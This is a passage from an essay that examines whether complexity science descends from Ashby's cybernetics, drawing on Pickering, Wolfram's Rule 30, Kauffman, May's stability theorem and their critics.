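Both the claim and the concession are overstated. Knowing the rule does help. Anyone can work out, without running the automaton, that after a million steps the row will have 2,000,001 cells, starting with 11001 and ending with 0001. A stable relationship with Rule 30 is also possible. For years, Wolfram's program Mathematica used it to generate random numbers, and users relied on the centre column being unpredictable in detail and balanced on average. Insurance companies have a similar relationship with house fires. But nobody seems able to work out the value of a distant cell in the middle without a long computation,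 and this narrower claim is enough to show that people can know exactly how a system works and still be unable to foresee what it will do.

### Likeness or influence?

Pickering interviewed Wolfram for the book, but in the 2010 talk he gives no example of anything that Wolfram took from Ashby.

Wolfram gives a different history in his notes to *A New Kind of Science*. He traces the name and the best-known origin of cellular automata to John von Neumann, who in the early 1950s was looking for an abstract model of self-reproduction, a topic that had come out of cybernetics. Wolfram says he came to automata through questions about how structure forms in the universe and about model neural networks, McCulloch's field. In a dismissive note on cybernetics, he writes that its founders hoped to understand living things by analogy with electrical machines but, using only traditional mathematics, captured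 very little of their complex behaviour.

Wolfram's automata most closely resemble Walker and Ashby's 1966 experiment, which covered the same 256 rules. If Walker and Ashby had connected each element to its two nearest neighbours, instead of to two chosen at random, they would have run these automata about fifteen years before Wolfram did. Wolfram knew of Walker's work by 2002, since he names Walker in his note on random Boolean networks, but that doesn't show he knew of it in 1981.

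On this evidence, Ashby and Wolfram are linked by likeness. They share a background in cybernetics, in the broad sense that includes von Neumann and McCulloch. Wolfram's link to Kauffman is firmer, at least in recent years, since in a 2025 essay he thanks Kauffman for discussions.

### New, or only laborious?

Anyone who starts Rule 30 from a single 1 will get the same millionth row, today or in a hundred years. Knowledge of it therefore does not go out of date, and in that sense it is not exceedingly complex. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of the centre column, and nobody will have to revise them unless they contain a mistake.

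One could conclude that the automaton produces nothing new and that its results just take a long time to work out. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau offered a middle position, calling a feature of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's parts and rules but we can derive it only by simulation. On this view, unpredictability can be a fact about the system and not just about human ignorance. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, even an observer with perfect knowledge and a very fast computer would have to go through the steps.

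Weak emergence supports much of Pickering's picture of an unpredictable world. A creature in a world of irreducible automata could not predict the future by reasoning, and would have to act and see what happened. But the rule and the starting row would still determine everything that happened. Pickering also speaks of "genuine novelty" in the world, and if he means that the future is open, Rule 30 cannot illustrate it.

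Kauffman has made a similar objection, though he did not direct it at Pickering. Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, in *More complex complexity*, distinguish three orders of irreducibility:

- In first-order systems, such as a gas or a cellular automaton, many parts interact under fixed rules and each part has a fixed set of possible states.
- In second-order systems, such as an ecosystem, the rules and the possible states change as the system develops. Feathers may have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly, and once birds could fly they carried seeds to islands, which created new ways to live there.
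- Third-order systems are human societies, where people also imagine possibilities and act on them, as the inventors of the internet did.

As in Kauffman's example of the swim bladder, they hold that nobody could list the possibilities in advance, which makes life's unpredictability "radically unlike" that of automata.

If Beckage and colleagues are right, Pickering chose his model from the wrong class, because most of the systems he cares about are living or social. But the objection to the swim bladder argument, that living things are still matter obeying physical laws, applies here too. If a large enough computer could simulate those laws, Rule 110 could in principle simulate them too. The distinction between first and second order would then be about which descriptions are useful to people, and automata would be a better model of the living world than Beckage and colleagues allow.

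### Predicting the outline

A system's broad behavior can be predictable even when its details are irreducible, as the gas laws show. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that this is true of many automata. They grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule that the blocks would follow.

Under Rule 146, a new cell is 1 if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting patterns look irregular. We can work out their larger-scale behaviour by hand if we divide the row into blocks of three, call a block black if it is 111 and white otherwise, and look only at every third step. Three consecutive 1s can come only from five in the row before, five from seven, and seven from nine. So a block will be black three steps later only if it and both its neighbours are black now. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, a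 class 1 rule under which every black stretch shrinks from both ends until it disappears.

This forecast is reliable, but it covers only the imminent disappearance of solid black blocks and leaves out the irregular pattern that fills the row afterwards. Beckage and colleagues argue more generally that prediction in irreducible systems involves losing information. They expect this trade-off to be best in first-order systems and worst in human societies.

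Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, including the universal Rule 110. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30, although they searched only small blocks. So their result counts against treating irreducible automata in general as hopelessly unpredictable, but not against treating Rule 30, the one in Pickering's picture, that way. It also suggests an answer to the problem Pickering raised. In a world made of automata, creatures that dealt only with large blocks of cells might find many stable patterns to live by.

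### Automata that adapt

A cell in Rule 30 reacts to its neighbours by the same rule at every step. It has no equivalent of the homeostat's stepping switch and no equilibrium to reach. Automata can adapt only if someone lets their rules change.

Wolfram tried this in the mid-1980s without success and returned to it in 2024. In *What's Special about Life?*, an essay published on his institute's site in November 2025, he treats an automaton's rule as a genome and the pattern it produces as the organism. In one experiment, cells could have four colours, and the goal was to produce, after 50 steps, a row of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow. Wolfram began with a rule that did nothing, then repeatedly changed one entry at random, keeping the change if the result was no further from the goal. A successful run took about 4,000 such attempts, although there are some 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules.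 The search was fast because partial successes accumulated, the reason Ashby had given in his argument about search times.

The patterns became more complicated at first and then simpler, which Wolfram measured by how far a standard compression program could shrink them. As the rules got closer to the goal, their irreducible behaviour was increasingly confined to small patches among regular, repeated structures. He also ran a version in which the goal was equal amounts of all four colours. Changing one cell spoiled most solutions. When he kept only mutations that still worked after a few such changes, the exact solutions that survived tended to look simple.

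If this holds for living things, Rule 30 is a poor model of them, since adaptation removes much of the behaviour that Pickering admires in it. Rule 30 better fits his broader picture, in which people find islands of stability in a world otherwise in flux. Wolfram draws a different lesson in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (2026), where he calls irreducibility the "raw material" on which evolution acts and argues that theory can show that the variety of living forms is in some sense inevitable. He is looking for a general theory of life, as Kauffman was in the 1990s.

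The adaptation in these experiments also runs in only one direction. Pickering notes that Ashby considered two ways of connecting homeostats. In the symmetric arrangement, all the units adapt to each other. In the asymmetric one, one unit's circuits are fixed and the others have to adapt to it, which was how Ashby thought of a psychiatrist and a patient. Wolfram's evolving automata are asymmetric because he sets the goal and it never changes in response to them. Pickering prefers the symmetric arrangement and bases his political hopes on it.

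Wolfram has come closer to that arrangement in his work on games. A note in *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram Science's *Games between programs*, describes a contest between all 256 rules, in which each program's next move depends on the past moves of both. The rules that won most often did so in rather simple ways. *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026) extends the contest to other kinds of program and also evolves the strategies. But each player's strategy is fixed within any one game, even if its moves depend on its opponent's, whereas Ashby's units changed their own circuits while they interacted.

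## Does complexity science continue cybernetics? The debate since 2010

Later researchers could be continuing Ashby's work in three senses. They may have got ideas or techniques from him, directly or through someone else. They may be working on a problem he worked on, whether or not they know it. Or they may share his picture of the world. Any of these can hold without the others. Wolfram explored the same 256 rules as Walker and Ashby, but there is no evidence that he got them from Ashby. A scientist can also borrow a technique while rejecting the outlook behind it.

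In a 2010 talk, Andrew Pickering said that Ashby's homeostat raised "problematics", or sets of connected questions, that "have fed into present-day work on complex systems". He called the link from Ashby through Alexander, Kauffman and Wolfram a "line of descent". Both phrases imply that Ashby influenced later work, though through the questions he raised. Pickering also covers the three men in the closing section of the Ashby chapter in *The Cybernetic Brain*. Beatrice Fazi, in her review *Cybernetics in Action*, reports his comment that Ashby had already set out Wolfram's topic, complexity within simplicity, in the 1950s. In a review of *The Cybernetic Brain*, A. M. Andrew describes Pickering as comparing Ashby with Kauffman and Wolfram, which is a weaker claim than descent.

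Ashby's problem is easier to see in Kauffman's work than in Wolfram's. Ashby asked how a system of many interacting parts could ever settle. Alexander asked this about design problems and Kauffman about genes. Wolfram wanted to know how very simple rules produce complicated behaviour, and he regarded a system that never settles as a discovery, whereas Ashby regarded it as a failure.

Pickering cares most about the shared picture of the world he sees in the homeostat and, in part, in cellular automata. A passage from the Ashby chapter, quoted in the blog post *Ecology, ontology, politics 1: Pickering's cyborgs* (2011), describes a world of "dynamic entities evolving in performative (rather than representational) interaction with one another".

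### From Ashby to Robert May

Ashby's influence on the study of complex systems is clearest in ecology. In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ashby published a paper in *Nature* about computer simulations of randomly linked systems. Each variable, if unlinked, would return to rest after a small push. Gardner and Ashby linked a certain share of the possible pairs of variables, with random strengths, and checked whether the whole system still returned to rest. In systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, the chance of stability fell as they added links, and it fell more abruptly in the larger systems. They suggested that a large system would be stable up to a critical density of links and then suddenly become unstable.

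Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, began his 1972 paper *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* with this result and calculated the critical point. Suppose a system has n parts, and each returns to rest at a rate of 1 when left alone. Each possible link exists with probability C, and the strengths of the links average zero, with a standard deviation of s. Each part then receives about nC influences, which push in both directions and partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of their number, to about s√(nC). May found that a large system is almost certainly stable if s√(nC) is below 1, and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1.

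If s is 0.5, for example, nC has to stay below 4. A system of 100 parts can then have up to about 4 per cent of the possible links, and a system of 1,000 parts only about 0.4 per cent. In both cases the average part can take about four inputs. Kauffman's networks have a similar limit, because disturbances spread through them once genes have more than two inputs on average.

May also found that a food web is more likely to be stable if its species are divided into separate groups, which is the remedy Alexander proposed for design problems. With Gardner and Ashby's link strengths, a random system of 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links has almost no chance of being stable. If the same number of links falls within three separate groups of four species, the chance is about 35 per cent.

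Many ecologists had believed that richer communities were more stable, so May's result started a long argument. Real food webs are not random, so researchers have since asked which patterns make them stable. In 2012 Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed that predator–prey links allow more complexity than random ones, while competition and mutual benefit allow less.

Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists May among the people Ashby influenced, and May's opening sentence confirms it. May took up the same problem as Ashby but shared Pickering's picture only in part. His theorem makes precise Ashby's finding about dense connection, which Pickering admires. But nothing in May's model adapts, and the theorem is a general law that uses three numbers to predict whether a system will be stable. It would fit comfortably into the physics that Pickering contrasts with cybernetics.

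### Outside the university

Pickering also argues sociologically that British cyberneticians mostly worked outside university departments, which he thinks affected both what they did and what became of it. When Davenport (2021) asked about their amateurism in the interview *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering answered that no institution held them to account, so they "could shoot off in all sorts of different directions". Working outside institutions was also a problem, because the second generation had no jobs or obvious sources of funding.

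According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, Stafford Beer wanted to do a doctorate in psychology after the war, but gave up when University College London told him to start again as a first-year undergraduate. He went into the steel industry, where he ran a research group of more than seventy scientists, and later worked as an independent consultant. He held many visiting professorships but never a full-time academic post.

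Jonathan Goodwin notes in *Is the Network a Brain?* that it matters to Pickering that Kauffman and Wolfram also worked largely outside mainstream academic institutions. In a footnote, Goodwin adds that it is hard to think of the Santa Fe Institute as outside the mainstream now. The institute was never very marginal, since senior scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory founded it in 1984 with others including the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann.

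The careers of the men in Pickering's lineage fit his argument only loosely. Kauffman was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania for about twenty years, and Alexander taught at Berkeley for longer. Wolfram published his four classes of automata while he was at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, before he started his company. Ashby was a professor at Illinois when he did the work that most resembles complexity science, with Walker and with Gardner.

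The argument also fits poorly with the idea that complexity science descends from cybernetics. A field with few academic posts has few students, and ways of thinking usually survive through students. Books and chance meetings can also pass on ideas, as they may have done between Ashby and Kauffman, but they leave less evidence. That two people both worked outside a university is also weak evidence that one learned from the other.

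### What the reviewers missed in the book

Goodwin's review also reports complaints from the historian of economics Philip Mirowski. Mirowski objected that Pickering ignored the computer, which he regards as the emblem of the cybernetic worldview. He also pointed out that the US Office of Naval Research funded the cybernetician Gordon Pask, one of Pickering's anti-establishment heroes, for fifteen years. And he thought Pickering had avoided an obvious likeness between Beer and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Goodwin found Hayek's name in neither the index nor the list of references.

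Pickering's book had already answered criticism of cybernetics' military ties. Fazi reports that he calls this criticism a "doctrine of original sin" and replies that sciences "are not tainted forever by the moral circumstances of their birth". He also stresses that British cybernetics began in psychiatry. This answers a complaint about origins, but the navy funded Pask for fifteen years and helped sustain his work. That funding also weakens the argument based on cyberneticians' marginal position, since someone without a university post can still depend on a large state institution.

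The spread of computers could explain much of the likeness between Ashby's work and that of Kauffman and Wolfram. Ashby built the homeostat and DAMS as physical machines, but he and Walker needed a computer for their 12,800 runs, and Kauffman and Wolfram also got their main results by computer. Once scientists could easily run systems of hundreds of simple parts, several of them were likely to try it, even without Ashby's influence.

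In a related criticism, Fazi suspects that Pickering's division between performance and representation would be hard to apply to computation, because a program is both a written text and something that runs. Rule 30 is an example, with its one-line rule and unforeseeable results.

Fazi also reports Pickering's view that mainstream science has not taken up the "strange ontology" of cybernetics, even though one can trace some lines of heritage. He blames this missed opportunity largely on the field's improvised social basis. Fazi replies that some cybernetic themes have become common. Many cognitive scientists, for example, now study thinking as something a body does in a particular place.

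In his review of *The Cybernetic Brain*, Steve Fuller disputes Pickering's picture of cybernetics. He agrees that cyberneticians rejected Newton's closed systems and were interested in complexity and emergence. But he thinks they "outdid Newton in aspiring to a godlike view of the world", and that Pickering avoids the subject. They modelled everything from a single brain to the whole globe, while openly admitting that their models were crude. If Fuller is right, Kauffman's search for general laws of order does continue cybernetics, because it shares the ambition that Pickering leaves out.

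### Other family trees

Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, found more of a break between cybernetics and later work. Her two-part history of self-organisation (2008–2009) starts with Immanuel Kant, who used the idea to distinguish living things from machines. The cyberneticians hoped to build machines with this property. From the 1970s, physicists and mathematicians used the same word for patterns that form in matter, as in thunderstorms. Keller objected that organisms and machines have functions and a thunderstorm has none, so a theory that covers all three leaves out what Kant wanted to explain.

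Her objection also applies to the line Pickering draws from Ashby to Kauffman and Wolfram. Ashby's homeostat has something like a task, which is to keep its magnets within limits, but there is no standard by which Kauffman's random Boolean networks or Wolfram's Rule 30 could succeed or fail.

The physicist James Crutchfield sees more continuity, but of a different kind from Pickering's. His essay *Requisite Complexity*, in the Santa Fe Institute's collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, describes today's complex-systems research as "a revival and extension of Norbert Wiener's cybernetics". The word "revival" implies an interruption, and Crutchfield traces the research to Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics.

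Crutchfield's essay introduces a paper that Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator, in their sense, is meant to keep some outcome as steady as possible. For example, a regulator might keep a greenhouse at the right temperature by heating it on cold days, opening the vents on hot days and doing nothing on mild ones. If it heated on only some cold days, the temperature would be less steady. If two different actions on a cold day had the same effect, it would need only one of them. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby called this matching of responses to states a model.

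By this definition, even a thermostat with no internal picture of the weather can count as a model. But Conant and Ashby went further, concluding that a successful brain must learn "by the formation of a model (or models) of its environment". This is hard to reconcile with Pickering's account of Ashby's brain as an organ that acts without representing. Pickering can still cite the homeostat, but Ashby's position in 1970 fits Crutchfield's view better.

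Crutchfield agrees with Pickering that the world is full of active, adaptive things and that prediction is inherently difficult. He still wants to find out how complex systems work and how to design them to do what people need. One of his tools is computational mechanics, a method of finding the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its past allows. For example, in one string of 0s and 1s, a 0 always follows a 1, while a fair coin decides what follows a 0. The model needs only two states, one for each possible last symbol. In the long run it predicts a third of the symbols with certainty, and no model could do better than chance on the rest. Pickering divides the sciences into those of the knowable and the unknowable, but this method measures how much of a single process is predictable.

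Cybernetics also has a link to cellular automata that does not involve Wolfram. In the notes to his article *What Is Agency?*, Pickering (2023) points out that the original model of autopoiesis was a cellular automaton. Autopoiesis is the theory, developed by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, that a living thing is a system that keeps producing itself. They published the model with Ricardo Uribe in 1974, well before Wolfram began working on automata. Ashby's role in this theory is also disputed. Froese and Stewart argued in 2010 that the theory cannot explain what is special about organisms because it grew out of Ashby's work. Bich and Arnellos replied in 2012 that Ashby was not central to it.

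In *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2024) uses "continuation" much more broadly, counting ecological thinking, artificial intelligence and complexity theory as continuations of the cybernetic project. Hardly anyone would deny that complexity science continues cybernetics in this sense, but we learn little about Ashby from it. Hui also groups artificial intelligence with cybernetics, whereas Pickering treats symbolic AI, which models thinking as the manipulation of symbols, as a rival to the cybernetic view of the brain.

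### "My own story"

Pickering has since described the connection more cautiously. His essay for the Santa Fe collection, *The Birth of Cybernetics*, introduces a 1943 paper on purposeful behaviour by Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow. It begins with Wiener's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the path of an aircraft for anti-aircraft gunners, and it treats information theory and digital computing as part of the history of cybernetics. Pickering calls cybernetics a field of work on complex systems that "has continued to mutate up to the present". That description can include complexity science even if it did not develop directly from Ashby's work. The choice of papers is modest evidence in Pickering's favour, since the best-known centre for complexity research now counts work by Wiener and Ashby among the field's foundations. But people can name predecessors in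 hindsight, so the collection does not show what influenced researchers in the 1960s or the 1980s.

In the notes to *What Is Agency?*, Pickering calls the emergent behaviour of simple automata a "parallel" in mathematics. He also admits that the homeostat is limited, since each unit has only 25 possible settings. He therefore calls its search a "sawn-off version of emergence", which suggests open-ended change without achieving it. This partly answers the objection that the homeostat and Rule 30 are closed systems that cannot produce anything truly new.

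Pickering was most direct in a talk to the Cybernetics Society in the summer of 2025. He said that he had been mistaken to look for a common essence in the founders' writings, because "cybernetics no more has an essence than does physics". Each founder had his own project, and Pickering had, in his words, "made up my own story" from some of their work. None of the founders had told that story or even used the word "ontology", though Beer came close when he wrote about exceedingly complex systems.

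This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because Pickering had already said in 2010 that his account had a creative element and wasn't a detached explanation of the history. But the newer statement affects the line from Ashby to Kauffman and Wolfram. If Ashby never wrote down the picture of an unknowable world, they cannot have got it by reading him. And if physics has no essence either, the contrast between a science of the knowable and a science of the unknowable becomes a difference of emphasis between some physicists and some cyberneticians.

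Pickering said he got no joy from Wiener's books and found Warren McCulloch "pretty baffling", so he built his history of cybernetics around other founders. That choice matters because McCulloch is the most likely link between Ashby and Kauffman.

Pickering could answer that a worldview can be present in what people build, whatever they write about it. Anyone who builds a homeostat or runs a random network would then be working with emergent behaviour, even if no one had passed the idea on to them. With this answer he would keep the claim that cybernetics and complexity science share a worldview, but give up the claim that one descends from the other. The shared worldview would also be hard to define, since Kauffman and Pickering drew different lessons from the same networks.

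Pickering still defends the story as a unifying idea. He thinks it goes deeper than any of the writings he drew it from and links the projects that fascinate him, from psychiatry to architecture, into a single paradigm. He also has practical reasons: he believes that cybernetics has become fragmented and marginal, and that people who saw its parts as a whole could find allies among philosophers, artists and Buddhists and start new projects. These reasons for adopting the idea now don't depend on whether any cybernetician ever believed it.

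Pickering says the practical results have been modest so far. He has tried bringing such people together on a small scale, which worked well but did not last. His recent examples of acting along with an unpredictable world come from flood control, wildfires and farming, and he did not mention Kauffman or Wolfram in the talk. He is no longer sure that cybernetics could be the centre of the wider movement he wants, and he suggested calling that movement "Another Future".
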